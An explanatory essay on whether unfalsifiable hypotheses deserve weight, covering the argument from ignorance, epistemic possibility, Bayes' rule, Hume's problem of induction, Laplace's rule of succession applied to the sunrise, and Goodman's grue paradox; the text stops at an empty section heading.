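# Possibility and probability: whether an unfalsifiable hypothesis deserves any weight

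## The argument from possibility and the terms needed to examine it

The argument from possibility is a way of defending a claim that has little or no evidence. The person making it points out that nobody can show the claim to be false, infers that the claim is possible, and concludes that other people ought to give it some weight. The argument draws on David Hume's eighteenth-century argument that no reasoning supports the step from what people have observed to what they have not, which some readers have taken to mean that almost anything might be true. The usual reply is that possibility is not probability, because a claim can be possible and still be far too unlikely to bother with.

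Suppose two neighbours are talking about footsteps in an empty attic. One thinks the house has a ghost. The other answers that people have looked for ghosts for centuries and never found one. "Nobody can prove there aren't any," says the first, "so you have to admit there might be one." The second neighbour admits to having no such proof.

Logicians since John Locke have counted this kind of defence as a fallacy, the argument from ignorance. *How Convinced Should We Be by Negative Evidence?* (Hahn, Oaksford and Bayindir, 2005) quotes the ghost argument as the textbook example and compares it with an argument that most people accept, that a drug is safe because no one has found any side effects. Both arguments start from a failure to find something, so the ghost argument's fault must lie in its details rather than in that shared pattern.

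The neighbour also asked for less than belief. "There might be one" is a modest request, and there is a philosophical case for it, which runs in four steps:

1. No argument justifies inductive inference, which is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, where the conclusion could be false although the premises are true.
2. So past experience rules nothing out.
3. So a hypothesis that nobody can refute is possible.
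4. So that hypothesis deserves some weight.

Step 1 is Hume's conclusion. He held that a justification would have to come either from logic alone, which cannot exclude a change in the course of nature, or from experience, which would assume what it is meant to justify. The test case for this step is whether the sun will rise tomorrow. The test case for step 2 is the hypothesis that emeralds are green until some date and blue afterwards, because past experience fits endlessly many hypotheses of that sort. Step 3 relies on the fact that nobody can refute the claim, and its test case is a spell for summoning the Devil. Step 4 needs more cases than the others, because "weight" has several meanings.

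### What "possible" can mean

A claim is logically possible when it contains no contradiction. In Hume's example, as described in Henderson's *The Problem of Induction*, all the bread people have eaten so far has nourished them, yet it is easy to imagine that the next piece will be poisonous. Few claims fail this test. One that does, from Norton's *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists* (2022), is that a legless snake is a quadruped, which the meaning of "quadruped" rules out.

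A claim is epistemically possible for a person when nothing that the person knows rules it out. A detective starts a case with many suspects, any of whom might be guilty, and the list shrinks as evidence comes in. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Modality* gives this example and also shows how epistemic possibility differs from logical possibility. It is logically possible that no human being ever existed, but nobody can think it epistemically possible. A claim can also be epistemically possible but mathematically impossible. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For someone who has seen neither a proof nor a counterexample, its truth and its falsity are both epistemically possible, although one of the two is mathematically impossible.

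The definition leaves open what it takes to rule a claim out, and the argument from possibility depends on the answer. Under one standard, entailment, a claim is ruled out only if something the person knows logically implies that it is false. This standard rules out almost nothing. Suppose a detective has the butler's fingerprints on the gun, powder burns on his hands, witnesses who say he had the only key, and film of him committing the murder. None of this entails that the butler did it, so his innocence remains possible. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that if a person may start only from experiences and the most basic beliefs, anybody could truly say "I might be standing on the moon right now".

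A looser standard counts a claim as possible only if its probability, given what the person knows, reaches some minimum. Any such minimum is arbitrary. Norton uses the example of one in a thousand. Getting no heads in ten tosses of a fair coin then counts as impossible, with a probability of 1 in 1,024, while getting none in nine tosses counts as possible, at 1 in 512.

The argument fails at a different step under each standard. Under entailment, steps 2 and 3 are true, but they are just as true of standing on the moon, and hardly anyone wants to give that weight. Under a threshold, "possible" already means "not too improbable", so step 4 needs little further support, but step 3 does not follow from step 2 because Hume's argument yields no probabilities. A defender of ghosts can answer that if induction has no justification, nobody is entitled to call ghosts improbable either. That may be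 right, though Henderson notes that Hume's point about what people can conceive does not rule out a proof that the next loaf is very likely, rather than certain, to nourish. Even if the answer succeeds, it removes the grounds for a low probability without supplying grounds for any other, so it favors the claim that there are ghosts no more than the claim that there are none.

The second neighbour may feel cornered partly because of how conversation works. On a view that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Dougherty and Rysiew, nearly every claim that could be either true or false is epistemically possible, so mentioning that one of them is possible would normally be pointless. Listeners therefore assume the speaker has some special reason for raising it. By conceding only that the claim might be true, the neighbour seems to have conceded that reason as well.

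Sometimes the speaker has not even shown that the claim is possible. The forum post *Beware arguments from possibility* observes that people who call something possible often mean only that it sounds plausible to them, which reflects the limits of their own reasoning. Showing that a claim is compatible with all the evidence requires checking it against that evidence. One commenter objects that "impossible" is an equally strong word, and that a feeling of plausibility is at least weak evidence of compatibility. Another recalls a joke from maths school about "proof by lack of contradiction", in which one assumes X, fails to reach a contradiction, and concludes X.

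Norton would go further and drop epistemic possibility altogether, arguing that it counts claims as possible merely because we don't know they are false. Nothing anyone knows rules out levitating wizards in a universe cut off from ours, and before the Apollo missions nothing known ruled out mountains on the far side of the Moon. The concept treats these cases alike, although people could see mountains on the near side and had good evidence about how they form. Norton calls a claim possible only if evidence supports it at least to some degree. This separates the two cases well, but it will not persuade anyone who accepts step 1, because they deny that evidence supports any claim about the unobserved.

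### Credences and Bayes' rule

"Improbable" also needs a definition. A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability, so someone with a credence of 0.8 that it will rain must have a credence of 0.2 that it will not. A prior is a credence before taking a piece of evidence into account, and a posterior is the credence afterwards. If someone has a credence of 0.3 in rain and raises it to 0.8 after seeing black clouds, their prior is 0.3 and their posterior is 0.8.

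Bayes' rule fixes how large the move should be, and it follows in a few lines from the definition of conditional probability. Write P(H | E) for the probability of a hypothesis H given evidence E. By definition it is the probability that both are true, divided by the probability of E:

P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E)

The same definition, with H and E exchanged, gives P(H and E) = P(H) × P(E | H). Put this into the first line:

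P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

Now write that equation once for a hypothesis H1 and once for its rival H2, and divide the first by the second. P(E) appears in both and cancels:

P(H1 | E) / P(H2 | E) = P(H1) / P(H2) × P(E | H1) / P(E | H2)

The posterior odds, on the left, equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if H1 is true divided by its probability if H2 is true.

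Arbital's *Introduction to Bayes' rule* gives an example in which 20 of 100 students have a disease and 80 are healthy, so the prior odds of sickness are 1 to 4. A test comes out positive for 90% of the sick and 30% of the healthy, a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. Multiplying the two gives posterior odds of 3 to 4, or a probability of 3/7, about 43%. Counting the students gives the same odds, since 18 sick students and 24 healthy ones test positive.

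Suppose the test were also positive for 90% of the healthy students. Then 18 sick students and 72 healthy ones would test positive, and the odds would still be 1 to 4. Whenever two hypotheses make the evidence equally probable, the likelihood ratio is 1, and no amount of such evidence changes their odds.

That makes the choice of priors very important, and Bayes' rule does not supply them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all black. The rules of probability and Bayes' rule don't settle whether this person should become more confident that the next raven will be black, because some coherent priors raise that credence and others lower it. Subjective Bayesians permit any coherent prior, while objective Bayesians add further requirements but disagree about what these should be. So someone can accept every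 step of the derivation and still doubt induction.

The rule does show what is wrong with the neighbour's defence if we treat "nobody has disproved it" as evidence and consider its likelihood ratio. Hahn and colleagues use a staff picnic to show how this ratio varies. The organiser, asked whether Smith is coming, replies that Smith hasn't said he's not. This is good evidence that he is coming if nearly everyone has answered the invitation, and no evidence if nobody has. Suppose, for illustration, that the odds of Smith coming start out even and that nine in ten of those staying away have already written to say so. Smith's silence is then ten times as probable if he is coming as if he is not, and the odds rise to 10 to 1. If only one in ten has written, the odds rise only to 10 to 9.

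The ghost argument resembles the picnic example with hardly any replies. Even if there were no ghosts, probably nobody would have proved it by now, so the lack of a proof is about equally probable whether or not ghosts exist. Hahn and colleagues trace the argument's weakness to this lack of sensitive tests, together with a low prior. They also asked 72 students to rate arguments that, like the ghost argument, drew a positive conclusion from the absence of a denial. The average rating was 3.36 on a scale from 0 to 10. The average was 6.16 for the argument that a book was on a library shelf, where the catalogue would probably have mentioned its absence.

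### Three ways to be unfalsifiable

A hypothesis is unfalsifiable when it is compatible with every observation anyone could make. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* gives the example "Unicorns exist", since failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there is none in another. Popper held that scientific statements must be falsifiable, so he put such claims outside science. But hypotheses can be unfalsifiable for different reasons, and Bayes' rule gives different results depending on the reason.

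No search can refute the claim that unicorns exist somewhere, but a failed search can still count against it. Suppose the prior odds on unicorns are 1 to 9 and that, if they exist, an expedition through the world's forests has an even chance of finding one. If the expedition finds none, the odds fall to 1 to 18, because that result is half as probable if unicorns exist as if they don't. Further failed searches would keep lowering the odds, but never to zero.

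Other hypotheses copy a rival's predictions. Imagine that a spirit moves the hands of a clock, and that under any inspection the clock looks and behaves just as if a spring were moving them. Both hypotheses predict the same observations, so the likelihood ratio between them is exactly 1 and no observation will ever change their odds. Our credence in the spirit can still change. Suppose we start with a credence of 0.2 in the spirit, 0.4 in the spring and 0.4 in a battery, then open the clock and find a spring. Our credence in the battery drops to zero, and the other two rise in proportion, so the spirit goes from 0.2 to one third. The spirit has become more probable only because the evidence ruled out the battery, and it is still half as probable as the spring.

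A hypothesis may also accommodate any result. Suppose a student believes that her lucky charm worked if she passes an exam, and that it saved her from something worse if she fails. No outcome refutes this hypothesis, but it can still become less probable, because the probabilities it gives to passing and failing must add up to 1. Say it gives each a half, while the rival hypothesis that she prepared well gives passing 0.9. Each pass then multiplies the charm's odds relative to its rival by 5/9, so ten passes in ten exams cut them by a factor of about 357. The student could avoid this loss by announcing after each exam that the charm had been bound to produce just that result. But this swaps in a new hypothesis each time, one of the 1,024 that name a complete sequence of ten results, and the prior has to be divided among all of them.

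### What "weight" can mean

In step 4, giving a hypothesis weight may mean only that its credence is above zero. In *But There's Still a Chance, Right?*, on the Read the Sequences site, Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts talking to a man who did not believe in evolution and suggested that humans and chimpanzees might have similar DNA by coincidence. Yudkowsky put the odds against that at something like two to the power of 750 million to one. The man replied, "But there's still a chance, right?" He was right in the sense that the credence is above zero. Some philosophers hold that everything possible must have a credence above zero, a requirement called regularity. The standard problem for this requirement is a coin that lands heads forever.

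The man wanted a credence large enough to matter. Yudkowsky suggests that people easily confuse this with a credence merely above zero because they can write down a tiny number but cannot feel how small it is, so any chance with a number attached seems worth keeping track of. He also concedes that he cannot remember where his figure came from, and that people who calculate odds like these are wrong far more often than the odds imply. A credence should therefore include the chance that the calculation is mistaken, which makes it much larger than the calculated figure, though possibly still too small to matter. The question of whether a hypothesis has weight in this sense arises in three kinds of case. There is no evidence for or against Russell's teapot, which is supposed to orbit the Sun. All the available evidence fits a world that began five minutes ago, complete with false memories, and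 it also fits being a brain in a vat. With Boltzmann brains, which are minds formed by random fluctuations, and with simulated people, the suggestion that most observers are deceived comes from theories that people may have good reason to accept.

Weight can also mean influence on a decision, which depends on the stakes as well as the credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple version of the link: someone with credence *a* in a claim should find it acceptable to pay 100 × *a* dollars for a bet that pays $100 if the claim is true. At a credence of one in a million, that bet is worth a hundredth of a cent, but a bet with a billion-dollar prize is worth $1,000. The link is imperfect, since a person who hates gambling may turn down a good bet on something nearly certain. Where it holds, though, a credence that is negligible by ordinary standards can still determine what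 a person ought to do if the prize is large enough. Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger asks for a wallet and promises an astronomical reward in return, is an extreme case of this reasoning.

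## Whether the sun will rise tomorrow: Hume's argument and Laplace's answer

Few beliefs about the future rest on more experience than the belief that the sun will rise tomorrow. If experience cannot support that belief, it can hardly support any other, so the sunrise is a fair test of the claim that no argument justifies inductive inference. Hume used this example in *Sceptical Doubts concerning the Operations of the Understanding* (1748), where he wrote that the statement that the sun will not rise tomorrow is as intelligible as the statement that it will, and no more contradictory.

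### Hume's dilemma

Hume had already given the argument in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739). It begins with how people learn what causes what. Adam, on his first day, could not have told from the look of water that it would drown him. People learn such things by repeatedly seeing one kind of event follow another, just as they have seen every night end in a sunrise.

Even if every night so far has ended in a sunrise, it does not follow that tonight will. Hume says that if we use reason to infer that it will, we must rely on the principle that unobserved cases resemble observed ones, which philosophers now call the Uniformity Principle. He recognises only two kinds of argument that could support this principle, and he rejects both.

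One kind of argument is demonstration, which proves a statement by showing that its denial is contradictory, as in geometry. Demonstration cannot establish the Uniformity Principle, because we can conceive of nature changing its course. Hume imagines something that falls from the clouds and looks exactly like snow, but tastes of salt or burns like fire.

The other kind is what Hume calls probable reasoning, meaning any argument from experience. Such arguments all move from observed cases to unobserved ones, so they all assume the Uniformity Principle. Suppose someone argues that predictions of sunrise have always come true, so tomorrow's will too. This argument also infers the future from the past, so it cannot justify inferences of that type.

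Hume's argument also applies if we explain the sunrise by saying that the Earth turns and nothing is about to stop it. Hume considered a reply of this form, that past effects reveal a lasting power in the objects that produced them. He answered that experience shows at most that the objects had this power on those past occasions. To conclude that they will still have it tomorrow, we need the same inference again, and defending that inference by pointing to more experience raises the same question again, without end.

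Hume concluded that custom, or habit, makes people expect the sunrise. He did not advise anyone to give up the habit ("As an agent, I am quite satisfied in the point"), and he thought anyone who called tomorrow's sunrise "only probable" would look ridiculous. Henderson reports a continuing dispute over whether Hume meant that inductive inferences are unjustified or only that reasoning does not produce them. Most readers have taken him to mean that they are unjustified.

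Saying that a failed sunrise is possible but very improbable does not answer Hume if the improbability comes from the long record of sunrises, because that relies on the inference he was questioning. Hume makes this point in *An Abstract of a Book lately Published*, where he says that Adam could not show "by any probable arguments" that the future must resemble the past, since all such arguments assume it. Anyone who wants to call a failed sunrise improbable needs a source for the probability other than experience.

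### Stove's charge

The Australian philosopher David Stove thought that Hume had reached scepticism only by assuming something false. Stove (1973), in *Its Further Interpretation and Generalization*, finds four premises in the argument:

1. Inductive inferences are invalid as they stand, and become valid only with the addition of the claim that unobserved cases resemble observed ones.
2. That claim is contingent, meaning that it could be false.
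3. No valid argument leads from necessary truths to a contingent conclusion.
4. All invalid arguments are unreasonable.

Hume states the first two premises and leaves the others implicit. Premises 1 to 3 show only that inductive inferences are fallible, which almost everybody accepts. Scepticism also requires premise 4, which Stove calls deductivism. Without it, a million sunrises might be a good reason to expect another, even though they don't prove there will be one.

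Stove also responded to the passages in which Hume rejects "probable" arguments. In *Hume, probability, and induction*, Stove (1965) points out that Hume uses the word for arguments with a particular kind of premise, not for arguments that make their conclusions likely. On this reading, Hume never considered whether experience might make a sunrise likely without making it certain.

In a later section of the *Treatise*, Hume considers a die with the same figure on four of its sides. He imagines someone saying that we can't be certain which figure will come up, but can be certain which is more likely. He asks what "likely" means here. If it means only that more sides bear that figure, the statement is a tautology, and it does not explain why the number of sides should affect anyone's belief. So Hume considered likelihood without certainty, at least for dice, and found that it raised the same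 difficulty.

Even if Stove is right about premise 4, rejecting it shows only that experience *might* support a sunrise. Showing that it does takes a further argument, which Stove developed from an idea of Donald Williams. Most large samples from a population have roughly the same proportions as the population. We can prove this by arithmetic, without relying on experience. The observed days are a large sample of all days, so they probably match the rest.

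Indurkhya (1990), in *Some remarks on the rationality of induction*, examined four proofs that Stove gave against Hume. He concluded that three refute something other than Hume's thesis, and that the fourth, which relies on sampling, tacitly assumes randomness. Defenders reply that a person with no reason to suspect bias may treat a sample as typical. That is hard to accept in the case of the sunrise, because the sample contains only past days and could not have included tomorrow. Whether future days will be like past ones is the question the proof was meant to settle.

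### Laplace's rule of succession

Stove tried to show by pure mathematics that a sunrise is *probable* given the record of past sunrises. Hume's point about what people can conceive does not rule this out. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had made the best-known calculation of this sort long before.

Laplace treated each day as a draw from an urn. He assumed that the sun has a fixed but unknown chance θ of rising on any given day, and that the days are independent given θ. For his prior over θ, he chose one that favours no value over another. He justified this choice by the principle of indifference, which gives alternatives equal credence when there is no reason to distinguish between them.

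The rest takes only a few lines. With this prior, every possible *number* of sunrises in n days is equally probable before anyone looks. There are n + 1 such numbers, from 0 to n, so

P(n sunrises in n days) = 1 / (n + 1)

By the same reasoning,

P(n + 1 sunrises in n + 1 days) = 1 / (n + 2)

The probability of one more sunrise, given n out of n so far, is the second quantity divided by the first:

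P(next sunrise | n sunrises) = (n + 1) / (n + 2)

This is the rule of succession. It gives the next sunrise a probability of 1/2 before any observation, 2/3 after one sunrise and 101/102 after a hundred. Hume had challenged anyone to produce a process of reasoning that supports a conclusion from a hundred instances that it would not support from one, and the rule is such a process.

Martin, Prim and colleagues (2026), in *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens*, quote Laplace's application of the rule of succession to the sunrise. He dated the start of history to 5,000 years earlier, counted 1,826,213 days on which the sun had risen, and gave odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that it would rise again. These odds are for someone who knows only the number of past sunrises, and Laplace added that they would be incomparably greater for someone who understood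 what regulates the days and seasons.

The rule gives odder results over longer periods. The probability that the sun rises on all of the next m days is (n + 1) / (n + m + 1). If m is 1,826,214, or about 5,000 years, this is exactly one half. So someone who would bet on tomorrow's sunrise at odds of almost two million to one should also think there is an even chance that the sun will fail to rise at least once in the next 5,000 years.

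### Equal credence for every history

Laplace's calculation seems to draw a conclusion about the future from mathematics and a rule about ignorance. But the rule does not say which alternatives to treat equally. Laplace spread his credence evenly over the possible chances of a sunrise. Someone else might spread it evenly over the possible histories of the world, meaning the possible sequences of sunrises and failures. For two days the results look like this:

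| History | Credence if every chance θ counts equally | Credence if every history counts equally |
|---|---|---|
| sunrise, then sunrise | 1/3 | 1/4 |
| sunrise, then failure | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| failure, then sunrise | 1/6 | 1/4 |
| failure, then failure | 1/3 | 1/4 |

A sunrise on day one eliminates the two lower rows. In the middle column, the first row then has twice the credence of the second, so the probability of another sunrise is 2/3, which matches the rule of succession. In the right-hand column, the two remaining rows have equal credence, so the probability is 1/2.

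If every possible history of sunrises and non-sunrises is equally probable, the probability that the sun will rise tomorrow is always 1/2, even after a million sunrises. Those sunrises rule out a vast number of histories, but the sun rises next in exactly half of the ones that remain. This assignment and Laplace's both obey the rules of probability, and people have used the principle of indifference to justify both.

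Machine learning has a version of this result in the no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s. Henderson reports Gerhard Schurz's form of them, in which any learning algorithm has an expected error of 1/2 if every logically possible sequence of future events is given equal credence. An algorithm that predicts more of the same would then do no better on average than one that predicts the opposite or one that tosses a coin.

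Roger White hoped that induction fails only in worlds with a very specific arrangement of things, so that giving equal credence to all the possibilities would make induction reliable. The theorems undermine this hope because, if each sequence counts as one world, there are no more worlds where induction does well than worlds where it does badly.

Tom Sterkenburg and Peter Grünwald accept the theorems but dispute what follows from them. The theorems count against algorithms that are supposed to draw conclusions from data alone. Many algorithms also take as input a model, which is a set of assumptions about the kind of process that produced the data, and mathematicians can prove that these algorithms do well relative to the model. Laplace's rule is one of these. It works if days are like draws from an urn, but no theorem guarantees that they are.

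Someone who gives equal credence to every possible history assigns the same probabilities as someone who is certain that each sunrise depends on a separate toss of a fair coin, so this attitude assumes a lot, though it may look more modest than Laplace's. On the coin-toss assumption, the probability of Laplace's 1,826,213 sunrises in a row was 1 in a number with 549,745 digits, compared with 1 in 1,826,214 on Laplace's prior. A person who began with a credence of one in a million that Laplace's prior was the better guide would be almost certain of it after seeing the record.

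This still does not answer Hume, because the comparison would equally favour any prior that gave the same probability to the past record of sunrises but a high probability to the sun not rising tomorrow.

### Whether the sun will always rise

Under Laplace's prior, the probability that the sun will rise on each of the next *m* days shrinks towards zero as *m* grows. The probability that it will rise for ever is therefore zero, and no number of sunrises can raise it. *From Hume to Jaynes* (Costa, 2025) calls this "probability dilution". Laplace's method was meant to explain learning from experience, but it allows great confidence in the next case and none in a universal law.

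The British scientist Harold Jeffreys proposed a remedy in 1939. He gave a prior probability of one half to the law that the sun always rises, and spread the other half evenly over the possible chances of a sunrise, as Laplace had. The probability of n sunrises in n days is 1 if the law is true and 1/(n + 1) if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is n + 1 to 1. Because the prior odds were even, the posterior odds are the same. The probability of the *law* after n sunrises is therefore (n + 1)/(n + 2), and Laplace's record gives odds of 1,826,214 to 1 in its favor.

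The result depends on the size of the lump of prior probability given to the law. Laplace's record raises a prior of one in a million to about 65 per cent, but it raises a prior of one in a billion to only about 0.2 per cent, and a prior of zero stays at zero. Costa objects that Jeffreys had corrected the arithmetic but not the logic, because the size of the lump is arbitrary and no data could determine it.

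The next table applies five priors to the same 1,826,213 sunrises. The third, a different proposal that Jeffreys made in 1946, spreads credence smoothly but favours values of θ near 0 and 1. The last, invented for comparison, puts the same lump of credence as Jeffreys's on a perverse law instead.

| Prior | Chance that the sun fails tomorrow | Chance that it rises for ever |
|---|---|---|
| Equal credence in every history | 1 in 2 | 0 |
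| Equal credence in every chance (Laplace) | 1 in 1,826,215 | 0 |
| Jeffreys's smooth prior of 1946 | 1 in 3,652,428 | 0 |
| Half on "the sun always rises", half as Laplace | about 1 in 3.3 trillion | 1,826,214 in 1,826,215 |
| Half on "the sun rises until today and never again", half as Laplace | about 1,826,214 in 1,826,215 | 0 |

All five are coherent. The evidence is the same in every row, so the rows differ only because of their priors. Most people would reject the last row, perhaps because its law is needlessly complicated, a reason that depends on the simplicity priors in the next case. But rejecting it requires a judgement that doesn't follow from the record or the rules of probability.

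### What a sceptic is entitled to conclude

The table does not support the argument from possibility. Even if experience gives no support to a sunrise, it does not follow that the sun may well fail to rise.

Hume did not show that the sun "may well" fail to rise. His dilemma applies equally to the claim that it will fail. No one can demonstrate that claim, because people can conceive of the sun rising. No one can establish it from experience either, because such an argument would rest on the Uniformity Principle or on an equally unsupported principle of reversal. If experience supports no prediction, it gives no more reason to expect the sun to fail than to expect it to rise.

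It also does not follow that sunrise and no sunrise are equally probable. That conclusion requires the principle of indifference, a substantive rule about credences that a thorough sceptic has no more right to assume than Laplace had. The result would also depend on how we list the alternatives. Listing "sunrise" and "no sunrise" gives each a probability of one half, while listing "on time", "late" and "never" gives each one third. Hume made a related point when he wrote that, where nothing limits the chances, every notion stands "upon a footing of equality", however extravagant. Even to calculate the odds for a die, we must first assume causes that make it fall, keep its shape and land on one of its sides.

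Counterinduction is the rule of expecting the opposite of what has usually happened, so it favours the prediction that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Its record is terrible, but a counterinductivist can take that as a reason to expect it to succeed from now on. Henderson uses this example, which goes back to Wesley Salmon, against philosophers who defend induction by its past success. Each rule can be used to justify itself, so this kind of justification doesn't favour either one.

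The sceptic's best answer is that they never said the sun will probably fail to rise. They said only that their opponent has no right to put the chance of failure at one in two million, because that figure came from a prior, and another prior would have given a half, or nearly one. This is correct as far as it goes, and none of the replies below refutes it without assuming something the sceptic can reject.

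But a sceptic who retreats this far can no longer conclude that an unrefuted hypothesis deserves some weight. If weight means credence, the sceptic has none to assign. Their state is probably best represented by an interval from 0 to 1 for every claim that is neither a logical truth nor a contradiction, since they can't say where in it the probability lies. Martin and colleagues note that under the standard extension of Bayes' rule to such intervals, a lower limit that starts at 0 stays at 0 whatever the evidence.

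So this sceptic gives the same probability interval to the sunrise, to its failure and to every other unrefuted hypothesis, whereas people who argue from possibility nearly always argue for one in particular.

### Replies that concede something to Hume

Some philosophers accept that no argument shows a sunrise to be likely and look for a weaker defence of expecting one. In 1938 Hans Reichenbach compared induction to an operation on a dying man. The doctor does not know whether the operation will save him, but knows that if anything can, it can. Reichenbach took induction to mean projecting the observed frequency of an event into the future. If the frequency of sunrises has a limit, this method will eventually come close to it and stay there, and if there is no limit, no method will find one.

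Reichenbach recognised that other methods have the same property. Henderson describes a family of them that add to the observed frequency a correction that shrinks to zero in the long run. One subtracts 1 from the observed frequency for the first ten million days and nothing afterwards. It reaches the same limit, but today it predicts that the sun will not rise tomorrow. Reichenbach preferred plain induction because it is simpler to use and, he thought, carries the smallest risk, but neither reason shows that it is the only method that can succeed.

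Schurz's proposal does better in the short run. It applies induction to methods of prediction instead of to events. His strategy predicts a weighted average of the available methods' forecasts, with weights that depend on how far each method's past success rate exceeds the strategy's own. Mathematicians have proved that in the long run this strategy does as well as the best available method, whatever sequence of events occurs. They have also proved limits on how far it can fall behind in the meantime. This is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems because they average over all sequences, whereas Schurz's result compares methods within each one.

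Suppose that one forecaster has always predicted that the sun will rise and another has always predicted that it won't. After 1,826,213 days the strategy follows the first. Schurz takes this as a non-circular case for ordinary induction, because using the strategy is reasonable on mathematical grounds and inductive methods have in fact had the better record. But he justifies only a policy. If the sun does not rise tomorrow, both the strategy and the best forecaster will be wrong, and the theorem will still be true.

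In *Hume's Problem*, Colin Howson grants the force of the usual complaint against Hume, that physical theories predict quantities to many decimal places and could hardly do so by luck. According to Henderson, Howson's own view is that Bayesian reasoning works like logic. Logic tells us what follows from our premises but not which premises to accept, and Bayes' rule likewise tells us what to believe tomorrow given a prior and the evidence. Howson accepts that the prior is an unproved premise. On his view, the person who expects the sunrise and the person in the last row of the table both reason soundly.

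Costa draws a bolder conclusion from a similar starting point. He follows the physicist E. T. Jaynes, who treated probability as an extension of logic to cases of incomplete information. On this view, we should ask which assignment of plausibility is most consistent with what we know, and it is a mistake to ask why the future should resemble the past. Costa says that this dissolves the problem of induction, and that expecting the sunrise is the most consistent attitude.

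That last claim seems to need more than consistency. Someone who gives every history equal credence is consistent but never learns anything about tomorrow. If the expectation of a sunrise comes out ahead, it must be because of "what we know", and Hume was asking what we know about tomorrow.

John Norton rejects a single general rule for induction and holds that each inductive inference depends on particular facts. Someone who has been under 40 on every birthday so far should not expect to stay under 40 for ever, and the reason comes from facts about ageing rather than from any formula about repeated cases. The sunrise inference similarly rests on facts about a rotating planet, which fits Laplace's remark that anyone who understood the seasons should ignore his odds.

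If there is no general principle of induction, Hume's charge of circularity has nothing to apply to. But the facts about the earth's rotation rest on other inductive inferences, which rest on others in turn. Norton holds that this regress ends harmlessly, while Schurz and Paul Thorn think it still leads to scepticism. Either way, the account is useful in practice, because it directs people who disagree about an odd possibility to look for the particular facts that bear on it.

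### A hypothesis that fits the data perfectly and has no support

Martin, Prim, Max Raner and Jonathan Williams want to answer the sunrise problem without a prior. Their model gives each hypothesis two numbers. Its *possibility* measures how compatible it is with the data. Its *support* is 1 minus the possibility of its negation, so a hypothesis has support only to the extent that the data count against every alternative.

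The possibility of a particular chance of sunrise θ is the total probability, if θ were the true value, of all the results that would fit θ as badly as the actual result does, or worse. This is a p-value. A hypothesis that covers many values of θ gets the highest possibility found among them, whereas with probability the credences of the separate parts add up. Joining many hypotheses that each fit the data fairly well therefore gives the combination no more support than the best of them has.

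After ten sunrises in ten days, the hypothesis that θ lies between 0.7 and 0.9 has a possibility of about 0.42. Its support is zero, because values nearer to 1 fit the data perfectly and lie outside that range. The hypothesis that a sunrise is more likely than not, with θ above 0.5, has a support of about 0.998, because the best-fitting value it excludes, 0.5, has a possibility of only 2/1,024.

The hypothesis that the sun always rises, with θ equal to 1, has a possibility of 1, since ten sunrises out of ten fit it as well as any result could. Its support is zero because values of θ slightly below 1, which allow the sun to fail eventually, also have a possibility of 1. More sunrises narrow the range of such values but never eliminate it. Laplace's prior assigned this law a probability of zero, which seems to count against it. Costa discusses a rival method, due to Lee, that gives the law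 full confidence after any unbroken run of sunrises and none after the first failure. The model of Martin and colleagues avoids both extremes by giving the law a possibility of 1, because nothing counts against it, and a separate support of zero, because nothing singles it out.

These two numbers make precise a distinction that the argument from possibility blurs. "You can't refute it" describes the first number, and it can be true while the second number is zero. A fully possible hypothesis can still affect what a person should do. Martin and colleagues recommend choosing the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss, given the possibilities that remain. In the sunrise problem, this keeps their estimate of θ below 1 after any finite run of successes, and generally between the estimates from Laplace's prior and Jeffreys's 1946 prior.

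The model is still open to Hume's argument, because it assumes that θ stays the same from one day to the next. It therefore excludes a chance of sunrise that was 1 until today and drops to 0 tomorrow. Martin and colleagues say that their inferences hold only within a model, and they treat comparing that model with reality as a separate step.

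## Emeralds that are green until a date and blue afterwards: infinitely many rival hypotheses

Laplace's rule and several other answers to the sunrise problem assumed that the chance of a sunrise stays the same from day to day. We can easily describe worlds in which a regularity lasts until some date and another then replaces it. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman described one with a single invented word in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). His example tests the second step of the argument from possibility, the claim that past experience rules nothing out.

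### One record and many laws

Goodman's word "grue" depends on a future date, say 1 January 2050. An object is grue if it is green and somebody examines it before that date, or if it is blue and nobody does. Every emerald examined so far has been green, and therefore also grue. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* puts it, each entry in a gemmologist's notebook that records a green emerald has an equivalent entry that records a grue one. The record therefore fits "all emeralds are grue" exactly as well as "all emeralds are green". The two hypotheses disagree only about emeralds that nobody examines before 2050, which would be blue if all emeralds are grue.

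The grue hypothesis does not imply that any emerald will change colour, though people often misread it that way. An emerald in a museum today counts as grue because it is green, and it stays green after 2050. The blue emeralds, on this hypothesis, are still underground and have always been blue.

Even if we grant Hume's Uniformity Principle, it gives us no way to predict the color of an emerald found in 2051, because a green one would resemble today's emeralds in being green and a blue one would resemble them in being grue. Henderson reports Goodman's complaint that Hume never explained why people project "green" into the future and not "grue". The same problem arises without invented words like "grue". One piece of copper conducting electricity supports the claim that all copper does, but one man in a room being a third son does not support the claim that every man in the room is.

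The year 2050 was an arbitrary choice. There is another grue hypothesis for 2051, another for 2052, and so on without end, and all fit the record perfectly. If people find at least one new emerald every year, no two of these hypotheses can both be true, because they disagree about the emeralds found between their dates.

Experience does rule out some hypotheses. Someone in 1900 could have proposed that emeralds would turn blue in 1910 or 1920, and green emeralds have since refuted both hypotheses. But Bayes' rule alone does not make a switch in 2050 improbable because the earlier ones failed to happen. Like the spirit and the spring in the example of the clock, "all emeralds are green" and the 2050 hypothesis gain credence by the same factor, so the prior odds between them do not change.

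A grue hypothesis with a fixed date is falsifiable, since one green emerald first examined after that date would refute it. The looser claim that newly examined emeralds will be blue from some unspecified date onward is unfalsifiable, because no number of green emeralds rules out a later date.

### How many rivals can be probable

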